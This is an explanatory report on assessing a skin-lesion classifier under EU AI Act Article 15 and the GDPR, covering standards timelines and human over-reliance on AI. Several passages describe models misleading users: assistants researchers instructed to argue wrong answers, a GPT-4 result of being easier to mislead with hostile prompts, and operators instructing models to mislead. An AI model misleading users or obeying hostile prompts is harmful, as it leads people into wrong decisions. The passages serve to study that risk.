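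| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning must limit biased feedback loops | How much resilience is possible |
| 5 | The system must be resilient to attacks by unauthorised third parties | Which attacks, and how strong |

The Act does not define robustness, so Nolte and colleagues infer its meaning from the threats in paragraphs 4 and 5. On their reading, robustness covers accidental causes of error, and cybersecurity covers deliberate ones. If the classifier misses a melanoma because the camera was blurry, that is a robustness problem, but if it does so because someone altered the photograph to hide the melanoma, that is a cybersecurity problem, even if the two images look alike.

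Engineers usually use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and accidents, as does ISO/IEC's draft standard 24029-3. A supplier's "robustness report" could therefore cover only one of them. B should check which of the two paragraphs each test supports.

EU law is also inconsistent about where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins. The 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, on which the AI Act builds, included resistance to attacks under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity, but an introductory passage of the final Act still counts it as part of robustness. The EU's Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats, yet a certificate under that law can count as evidence of compliance with paragraph 5, which deals with deliberate attacks.

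The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also lets a system satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products. That act excludes medical devices, so the supplier of the lesion classifier cannot use this route.

### How much robustness is enough

Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 1 as a general principle and paragraph 4 as what that principle means for robustness. But they point to other articles that soften the requirement. Under those articles, the supplier has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the Act's requirements against one another, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

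These softer rules matter when a supplier has to choose between versions of a classifier. As in the earlier comparison, the version whose accuracy drops less with a new camera may still miss more cancers with every camera. A literal reading of "as resilient as possible" would favour that version, whereas a supplier balancing robustness against accuracy would choose the one that finds more cancers.

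Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" against attacks, without the words "as possible". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for cybersecurity may be slightly lower, since a supplier has less control over attackers than over its own errors. That is a lot to infer from a small difference in wording, and no court can settle the question until the article applies.

Paragraph 1 also requires consistent performance, but does not explain how to measure it. Nolte and colleagues mention variance over time as one possibility. Variance alone could give odd results. If the share of melanomas found rises from 84% to 88%, 92% and 96% over four quarters, its standard deviation is 4.5 points. If the share stays at 90% for three quarters and then falls to 80%, the standard deviation is 4.3 points. The system that suddenly got worse would count as more consistent than the one that steadily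 improved.

Some variation is also due to chance. Even if the true rate stayed at 90%, the rate measured on 100 melanomas a quarter would have a standard deviation of three percentage points. Setting a minimum level, a tolerance and a fixed schedule of tests would therefore be a better way to show consistency. The supplier has to plan for this early, because "lifecycle" may include design and development as well as use.

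### The whole system, not just the model

Most research tests a model, but Article 15 applies to the whole system. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the supplier should assess each component and then combine the results. Suppose 99% of photographs upload correctly, the software's quality check accepts 97% of those it should, and the classifier finds 90% of the cancers it receives. If the failures are independent and nobody follows up the lost photographs, the system finds 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 86% of cancers, which is below the 87% minimum in the earlier contract even though the classifier alone meets it.

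Paragraph 4 allows for backup plans, so the supplier could fix this without changing the model, for example by having the software send every rejected photograph to a dermatologist. The paragraph also calls for organisational measures, such as training clinic staff to notice a failed upload. Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions for attacks, though the Act separately requires B to take both technical and organisational measures when it uses the system.

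The supplier might build the classifier on another company's general-purpose model. The Act requires makers of the most powerful of these models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity, but does not explicitly require them to make the models robust. (Nolte and colleagues note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use one word for both "adequate" and "appropriate", so the difference in English may mean nothing.) The supplier therefore cannot rely on the model maker's compliance and has to test the finished classifier. The amended Act requires a written agreement in which the model maker promises to provide the information and technical access the supplier needs.

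### Where Article 15 covers fairness and privacy

Paragraph 4 addresses fairness by dealing with biased outputs that influence a system's later inputs. It covers only systems that continue to learn after sale, which Nolte and colleagues interpret as online learning, where a model updates itself as new data arrive. The rule may not apply to the lesion classifier, because its weights stay fixed until the supplier retrains it. A similar feedback loop could still lower the classifier's accuracy, and the supplier would then have to deal with it under paragraph 1.

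Paragraph 5 addresses privacy by listing "confidentiality attacks", such as membership inference, among the threats specific to AI. The others are manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "model flaws". "Model flaws" has no settled meaning in research, and Nolte and colleagues suggest limiting it to flaws that an attacker could exploit.

They also propose deciding whether a weakness is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with fixed rules written by people. A stolen password would still give an attacker access to patient files, so that weakness is not specific to AI. Membership inference would stop working, because rules not derived from patient records cannot reveal who was in them.

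Article 10 requires suppliers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Lower accuracy for patients with darker skin can therefore concern both Article 10 and Article 15. The supplier has an Article 10 problem if the training data contain too few photographs of darker skin, and also an Article 15 problem if a new camera then lowers accuracy for those patients.

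The technical documentation required by the Act must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a supplier could fully document a ten-point difference in accuracy between skin tones and still have to argue about whether it is acceptable.

### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR uses some of the same words as the AI Act but with different meanings. It already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk.

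| GDPR duty | What it means for the lesion classifier | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Use only the patient data that a test needs | Whether the test is large enough |
| Accuracy of personal data | Correct a record that gives the wrong diagnosis or skin tone | The share of lesions the model gets right |
| Security of processing | Protect records, and restore the service after a failure | Whether the model copes with a new camera |
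| Special-category data | Find a specific legal ground for using health or ethnicity data | Whether the results are fair |

Accuracy causes the most confusion. A model can be right for 93% of patients while one patient's file contains someone else's biopsy result. The GDPR requires the hospital to correct that file, however accurate the model is. A wrong prediction does not necessarily make a record inaccurate, provided the record clearly presents it as a prediction. But if B's software enters "benign" as a diagnosis and a biopsy later finds cancer, B has to correct the entry.

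The GDPR's security rule, Article 32, mentions the "resilience" of the systems that hold and handle personal data. A hospital could meet this duty by restoring its server within minutes of a power cut, yet still run a classifier that misses a quarter of melanomas in darker skin. The rule does require organisational measures against attacks, so it partly fills the gap left by Article 15(5) of the AI Act.

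Data minimisation can allow large robustness tests. The GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires, so a calculation of the necessary sample size can justify using a lot of data. In the earlier example, B needed about 2,800 photographs of darker skin per camera to show that the true drop was below six points when the measured drop was four. This justifies using that many photographs, but not copying 28,000 complete patient files. For each photograph, B needs the diagnosis, the camera, the skin-tone group and a code that lets authorised staff trace errors, but not names or addresses.

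### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The skin-tone label is harder to justify. The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* include health data and data on racial or ethnic origin among the GDPR's special categories. Skin tone is not on the list, but it can indicate ethnic origin, and a lesion photograph linked to a diagnosis is health data anyway. The GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. B can photograph patients to treat them, but that does not automatically allow it to use the photographs to test a supplier's product.

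One exception is explicit consent, but the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. The AI Act offers another route. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the original rule, Article 10(5), which allowed only suppliers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers such as B and suppliers of other AI systems.

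According to the amendment's introduction, the change was made because a deployer's actions can cause bias too. B's choice of camera is an example. The route is open before the high-risk duties apply, so that suppliers can prepare.

Using the data must be "strictly necessary", and B has to meet all of these conditions as well as the ordinary GDPR rules:

| Condition | What B could do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | Explain that artificial images based on A's photographs do not show how B's camera captures darker skin |
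| Limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Replace names with codes and store the key separately |
| Strict, documented control of access | Admit only named staff with a duty of confidentiality, and keep a log |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Run the test on B's own computers |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Delete the skin-tone labels and keep the totals |
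| A written record of why the data were necessary | Include the sample-size calculation |

The ban on access by other parties makes it harder for hospitals to pool their data. Ten hospitals could still each count the melanomas found and missed in every group and share only the totals. Very small totals can identify people, and B sees only about two melanomas a month in darker skin, so quarterly totals would be safer than monthly ones.

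The same condition leaves unclear whether an independent tester that handles data on B's behalf counts as one of the "other parties". The GDPR distinguishes such a company from a third party, but Article 4a refers simply to "other parties". B can avoid the problem by having its own staff run a test program that the tester supplies.

B may have to delete the skin-tone labels once it has corrected the bias, which makes repeated tests more difficult. A tester can compare two versions of the classifier more precisely on the same photographs, and B can keep the photographs in the medical records if it needs them there for treatment. But for the next test, B would have to label a sample again and record why that was necessary.

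In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities published an opinion on the proposed amendment. According to National Law Review, they recommended keeping the strict necessity standard and clearly limiting the rule's scope. The final text applies that standard to both suppliers and deployers. It also covers only the detection and correction of bias, so B could not use it to collect ethnicity data for a general test of camera quality.

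Article 4a allows B to test for bias but does not require it to. If B wants the supplier to run such tests before Article 10 applies, it should put them in the contract.

### When the model itself contains personal data

B also needs to know whether the classifier it installs contains personal data about A's patients. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities have to decide case by case whether such a model is anonymous.

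Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the supplier or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB sets no numerical limit, but it lists membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction among the attacks a supplier could test for. An attack that is right only 53% of the time does not show that every patient is protected, because it might still identify a few with near certainty. Differential privacy with a small ε, applied to each patient, would be stronger evidence of protection than one failed attack.

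Retraining a model can also change whether it is anonymous. Adversarial training can make membership inference much easier, so a supplier that uses it to improve the model's defence against altered photographs may weaken its case that the model is anonymous. The supplier should repeat the assessment for each retrained version.

If the model is not anonymous, storing and running it may mean processing data about A's patients, and B needs a legal ground for that. Under the opinion, B, as the deployer, should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the supplier obtained the training data lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, but it still applies to every photograph of B's own patients that the classifier analyses.

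### When the rules take effect

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on AI in regulated products |
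| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and exam scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

The lesion classifier belongs in the last row. The exact duties that will apply to it are still uncertain, because the Commission may limit some of them where medical-device law gives equal or better protection. Medical-device law and the GDPR already apply, but until August 2028 B has to rely on its contract for anything that only Article 15 would require.

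A supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a classifier in 2029 that nobody has assessed under Article 15. This rule also discourages suppliers from making improvements that might count as a significant change, such as retraining for new cameras. The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, so a public hospital should check whether that deadline covers its purchase.

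### The missing robustness standard

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into requirements that a supplier can test. A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and authorities then presume that a supplier who follows it complies with the duties it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

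By December 2026 the Commission had listed one such standard, EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a supplier organises its work, so a supplier can follow it in full without gaining any presumption that its classifier is robust.

Robustness has had a more complicated history. In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported that a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was about to go to the Commission for review. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency and had no part for accuracy or robustness. On 4 August, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, recorded a new project for robustness alone, Part 5, as well as Part 4, on accuracy.

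| Subject | Main article of the Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Open for public comment since October 2026 |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Listed in October 2026 |

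DIN gives no reason for the split, but it most likely follows the Commission's original request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* summarises that request, which has logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as separate items, in the same order as the five parts. Separate parts would also let the Commission list one before another is ready.

Because of the split, buyers looking for the robustness requirements may order the wrong document. DIN still lists a draft of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the draft's summary describes transparency.

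The two new parts will need to be compatible, because a robustness test usually compares accuracy under two sets of conditions. If one standard let the supplier report overall accuracy and the other used the share of cancers found, B could not combine the results.

The robustness standard may come too late for the first deadline. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October 2025 that public consultation on the quality management draft would begin within weeks, and the Commission listed the final standard about a year later. That process was not especially smooth, since the draft initially failed to win enough votes and drew 1,288 comments. At the same pace, consultation on the robustness standard would have to begin by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to list it by December 2027. DIN's entry for Part 5 shows only a planned number and no draft, so August 2028 is more realistic.

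Even a finished standard may leave important choices to suppliers. ETUC describes the bias draft as covering bias that suppliers and deployers do not intend, whether from the data or the model's design. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over what counts as fair. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. If a standard allows each supplier to choose its own groups and limits, B would learn little from it about B's own patients.

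### Documents to ask for

The supplier has to give B the instructions for use. It has to show the full technical documentation only to authorities and the bodies that assess the product, so B should secure access to the rest through its contract. The law firm edition Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text and helps to check whether a document cites the current rules. An assessor should ask for:

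1. A statement of whether the system is high-risk and why, with its version number, the date of first sale and a list of design changes since then.
2. The instructions for use, including the accuracy figures, the measures behind them and the conditions known to reduce performance.
3. The risk-management file, which should explain why the chosen level of robustness is appropriate and which risks remain.
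4. The robustness test report, with the target, range of changes, tolerance, minimum level and sample sizes, and results for the whole system as well as the model.
5. The accuracy and robustness results for each group of patients, with margins of error.
6. The description of the training and test data, and the supplier's examination of possible biases under Article 10.
7. The security test report, covering manipulated training data, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, with the attack settings.
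8. The data protection impact assessment, the legal grounds for using the training data and, if the supplier calls the model anonymous, the evidence for that.
9. The Article 4a records, if anyone used special-category data to look for bias, including the plan for deleting them.
10. The plan for monitoring the system after sale, including how the supplier will detect feedback loops and which updates will lead to new tests.
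11. The declaration of conformity and any certificate, once the Act requires them, with the exact standards and the articles they cover.

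## Telling users how far to rely on the system

The supplier has to state the classifier's accuracy in its instructions for use. But a doctor at hospital B who reads "93% accurate" still has to decide whether to believe the label on a particular photograph. In experiments, people often follow wrong outputs and sometimes ignore right ones. The hospital's staff therefore need to know where and for which patients the classifier has worked, and what to do with other cases.

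### Robustness, trustworthiness and trust

Robustness is a property of the system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves reliance for a particular task. Trust is an attitude of the user, as Bareis (2024) explains in *The trustification of AI*, and it can be mistaken. Each can occur without the others:

| Invented case | Robust to new cameras? | Deserves reliance? | Do doctors trust it? |
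|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds 95% of cancers with every camera, but doctors ignore it after one obvious miss | Yes | Yes, as an aid | No |
| It finds 90% of cancers with A's camera and 60% with B's, and B's doctors follow it | No | No, at B | Yes |
| It finds 90% with every camera, and a clinic wants to use it instead of a doctor | Yes | No, because it misses one cancer in ten | Yes |
| It fails with new cameras, but A uses only the old one and the software blocks all others | No | Yes, as an aid at A | Perhaps |

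The first two cases have real counterparts. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than humans did. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

People often rely too much on language models. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly controlled. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people in the first experiment solved about 46% of the puzzles alone, 71% when the assistant was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong advice. Access to the assistant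 also made people more confident, even when they had made errors.

Paying people for correct answers may not help much when a model gives wrong advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Accuracy was 27% without the model, 9% with it, and 16% when people had the model and were paid for correct answers. These experiments tested wrong advice rather than changed conditions, but a classifier that fails with a new camera also gives wrong answers, in labels that look the same as before.

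People can also lose trust in a system without using it less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust after language models had given them false information, while 49% reported no change. One participant had become suspicious of ChatGPT but used it as much as before.

### Can a machine be trusted at all?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the expert group behind the EU's 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", yet called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the objection to a distinction between trust and mere reliance. A driver may be disappointed when a car's brakes wear out, but can feel betrayed if a mechanic only pretended to check them. On this view, trust assumes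 that the other party has goodwill or will respond to being counted on. A classifier has no goodwill and cannot respond in this way, so the word "trustworthy" does not apply to it.

The critics Freiman reviews draw different conclusions from this. Joanna Bryson wants to hold the people behind a system to account instead of trusting the system. Mark Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", and argues that if trusting only means predicting performance, it is the same as relying. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong accept trust in an AI system if "system" includes the people who build and run it. Freiman worries that talk of trustworthy machines shifts responsibility onto things that cannot bear it. If the classifier misses a melanoma, for example, the people who chose the camera may still be responsible.

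Defenders of trust in AI reply that this concept of trust is too narrow. Braun, Bleher and Hummel point out that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions. Weydner-Volkmann and Feiten find the word useful because it draws attention to laypeople who are vulnerable when someone attacks or misuses a technology.

Another reply revises the definition of trustworthiness. The philosopher Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person is competent and responds to the fact that others are counting on them. The second condition is necessary because a competent person can decide not to help. On this view, a machine cannot make that choice, so it only has to be reliably competent, meaning accurate under normal conditions and robust when they change. A passenger could then judge a human taxi driver and a driverless taxi by the same standard.

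In this account, performance and robustness are central, and privacy matters only when it is part of doing the task well. Software that transcribes court hearings does its job badly if it leaks what witnesses said. But software that identifies the style of paintings in public collections has no confidential data to protect, and memorizing its training images may help it explain its answers.

The account suits a doctor deciding whether to believe a label, but it has two weaknesses. First, it defines trustworthiness relative to the user, so a classifier that leaks the identities of A's patients could still be trustworthy for B's doctors, unless protecting those patients is part of the task. Second, an operator can instruct a competent language model to mislead people, so the user also depends on the operator's goodwill.

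This dispute will probably continue. Bareis notes that the EU's rules never define trust, and *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the disagreement to four worldviews. B doesn't need to settle it, because both sides accept that people rely on machines and can rely on them too much.

### Stated accuracy and observed errors

Yin and colleagues tested whether telling people a model's accuracy changes how they use its predictions. They asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others received no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions and learned halfway through that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

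People switched to the model's prediction more often when the stated accuracy was higher. This effect shrank after they learned the real result, but did not disappear. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy had little or no influence on people who had learned that the model was right only 55% of the time. An advertised accuracy of 93% may therefore keep influencing B's doctors after a blurrier camera has reduced the actual accuracy to 88%, since a drop of five points is hard to notice.

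*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that people's willingness to follow a model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence in each prediction. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that explaining accuracy figures with familiar analogies helped people understand them, but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

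People seem to trust language models highly at first and lose that trust only when they find out about errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed some assistants always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The researchers conclude that, in this case, the assistant's record made no difference.

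Doctors at B soon learn of the classifier's false alarms from biopsies, but they may not learn of a missed melanoma for months. They could come to doubt the label "malignant" while still trusting "benign", even though a wrong "benign" is more dangerous. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern with faulty reasoning by language models. People who noticed the fault trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as when there was no fault.

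### Warnings, explanations and sources

A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add but may do little. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that readers may take such a notice as a sign of honesty, and stop noticing it after seeing it many times. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) discusses a randomised experiment with 400 people and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. However, Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

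Warning users about particular inputs has better support. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions. Predictions for inputs unlike the training data needed larger corrections, but participants who saw both familiar and unfamiliar inputs corrected both by similar amounts. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind. Warning them about unfamiliar inputs reduced this distance by 35%, confirming that inputs were familiar reduced it by 28%, and doing both reduced it by 49%. The experiment used numerical predictions, so the effect on cancer diagnosis could differ.

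Confidence displays are harder to interpret. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) found that showing a chatbot's confidence or sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy its answers seemed. The effect disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. In interviews, some people thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was correct.

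Explanations can make people accept more answers of both kinds. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
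| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answers, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Only the links led people to accept both more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The links led to real and mostly accurate sources, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one.

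### How to measure appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures the two ways of failing:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs.

If the classifier mislabels 100 photographs and doctors accept 30 of those labels, over-reliance is 30%. Both this rate and under-reliance, the share of correct labels that doctors reject, should be low. Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these measurements, since a doctor may report high trust in a system simply because it usually agrees with them.

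The simple rates have a similar flaw. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, people who accept advice may have held the same view already. Testers therefore usually record the user's own answer first, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They can then calculate two narrower rates:

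- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, out of those where the user was wrong at first and the system was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the user kept the right answer, out of those where the user was right at first and the system was wrong.

These two rates should be high. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used them in a test with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and citations of a language-model system called CORA, and could then change their own answer. The published counts imply these results:

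| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Doctor finally right | Doctor finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 44 |

Relative AI reliance was 110/171 = 64% and relative self-reliance was 31/48 = 65%, so doctors resisted good advice about as often as they gave in to bad advice. The simple rates make over-reliance look much more common than under-reliance. When CORA was wrong, doctors ended up wrong in 61 of 92 cases, which suggests over-reliance of up to 66%, but in 44 of those 61 cases the doctor had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer. Under-reliance was only 67/644 = 10%, largely because when CORA was right, doctors had usually been right before seeing its answer.

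CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but its own answers were right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting them. Always accepting its answers would be a poor rule in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient and learn things that no exam question contains.

Citations had a mixed effect. When CORA was wrong, 23 of 25 doctors who saw no support for its answer in the citations kept their own right answer, compared with only 8 of 23 who thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the citations. The difference is still large enough that a test of a system with citations should include misleading citations.

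B can run the same kind of test with the lesion classifier, reporting results for melanomas and benign lesions separately because errors on the two do unequal harm. The classifier makes few errors, so B has to add photographs that it misclassifies. B should not reveal the correct answers during the test, or doctors will learn to expect more errors than they would see in the clinic.

### A statement for doctors at hospital B

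The statement below uses B's detection rates for the later version of the classifier. Suppose the figures come from the pooled totals of ten hospitals that use the same camera.

| Part | Text for doctors |
|---|---|
| Purpose | This software labels a photograph of one skin lesion on an adult "malignant" or "benign". Examine the lesion and record your own opinion before you open the label. |
| Tested conditions | We tested version 2 on photographs that clinic staff took with B's standard camera on factory settings. |
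| Result for lighter skin | It found 423 of 486 melanomas and missed 13 in every 100. The true number missed is probably between 10 and 16. |
| Result for darker skin | It found 40 of 54 melanomas and missed 26 in every 100. The true number missed is probably between 14 and 38. |
| False alarms | It wrongly flags about 7 in every 100 benign lesions in both groups. Only about one in five "malignant" labels is correct. |
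| Untested conditions | We have not tested other cameras, changed camera settings, patients' phone pictures or children. Do not use the label in these cases. |
| Second opinion | Ask a dermatologist if you disagree with the label, if the lesion has changed, if conditions are untested, or if the label is "benign" and the patient has darker skin. Never cancel a planned biopsy because of a "benign" label. |

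The statement gives missed melanomas because the share of "benign" labels that are correct would sound too reassuring. If 2% of lesions are malignant, a "benign" label is right about 99.4% of the time for patients with darker skin, but a classifier that labels every lesion benign would be right 98% of the time.

The rule for darker skin takes a lot of work, because B photographs about 100 lesions in darker skin a month and the classifier labels about 92 of them benign. Reviewing all the benign results could catch up to six missed melanomas a year. B can drop the rule if a better version of the classifier closes the gap.

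The dermatologist should give an opinion before seeing the label. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people helped with questions on which a model had low confidence. Those who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. People who worked on parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. Raees and Papangelis also report that second opinions, and methods that make users think before they accept advice, have improved reliance, while showing the AI's uncertainty has had no effect.

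The warning about untested conditions should appear next to the photograph it applies to. If the image file records the camera model, the software can compare it with the list of tested cameras and either confirm a match or hide the label. The software cannot detect every change, so B also needs a way for staff to report new equipment or odd results, as *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* recommends.

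B should test the statement before relying on it. It could randomly assign doctors to use the classifier with or without the statement, then compare how often they abandon a correct opinion because of a wrong label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 35% to 20%, B would need about 135 cases in each group in which the doctor was right at first and the classifier was wrong. Chanda and colleagues had 48 such cases, so B would probably have to run the test jointly with other hospitals.

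## Deciding whether one requirement should cover robustness, fairness, privacy and trust

Hospital B could ask only for a "trustworthy" lesion classifier, or it could write separate requirements for robustness, fairness, privacy and doctors' reliance on the system. Grouping these qualities can mean giving them a shared definition, a shared list or a combined score. The choice matters most when a system does well on one quality and badly on another.

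### Definitions, lists and scores

A shared definition makes one quality part of the meaning of another. If "robust" includes "fair", a classifier that misses more melanomas in darker skin is not robust, even if its performance never changes. A list keeps the meanings separate but requires the supplier to satisfy every item. A combined score gives each quality a number and averages them.

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, with "robust" covering social as well as technical harm. They also list seven requirements, in which "technical robustness and safety" is separate from privacy and from fairness. A supplier could therefore call a system robust in the narrow technical sense while a buyer understands the broader one.

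The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which date from 2019, are a list too. So are the characteristics in the US framework from NIST, which AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises. The three documents group the qualities differently:

| Document | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
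| EU guidelines | With safety | With diversity and non-discrimination | With data governance |
| OECD principles | With security and safety | With human rights and democratic values | In the same principle as fairness |
| NIST framework | Within "valid and reliable" | With the management of harmful bias | Separate |

Some benchmarks test language models against such lists. DecodingTrust, from 2023, tests eight aspects, including privacy, fairness and three kinds of robustness. TrustLLM, from 2024, covers six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Both give separate results for each aspect, but a public leaderboard based on DecodingTrust also averages its eight scores.

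An average score can hide the weakness a buyer most needs to know about. DecodingTrust found that GPT-4 usually did better than the older GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but was easier to mislead with hostile prompts because it followed instructions more closely. Those models are long out of date, but the same could happen with any system that gets better at following instructions.

### What separate teams can miss

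One fault can make a system both less robust and less fair. Suppose B's camera underexposes darker skin, and this explains both the fall in melanoma detection in patients with darker skin, from 86% to 74%, and the 13-point gap between the groups. If a new exposure setting raises their detection rate to 84%, the drop shrinks to 2 points and the gap to 3. A robustness team that looked only at the overall drop of 2.1 points might never have investigated the camera.

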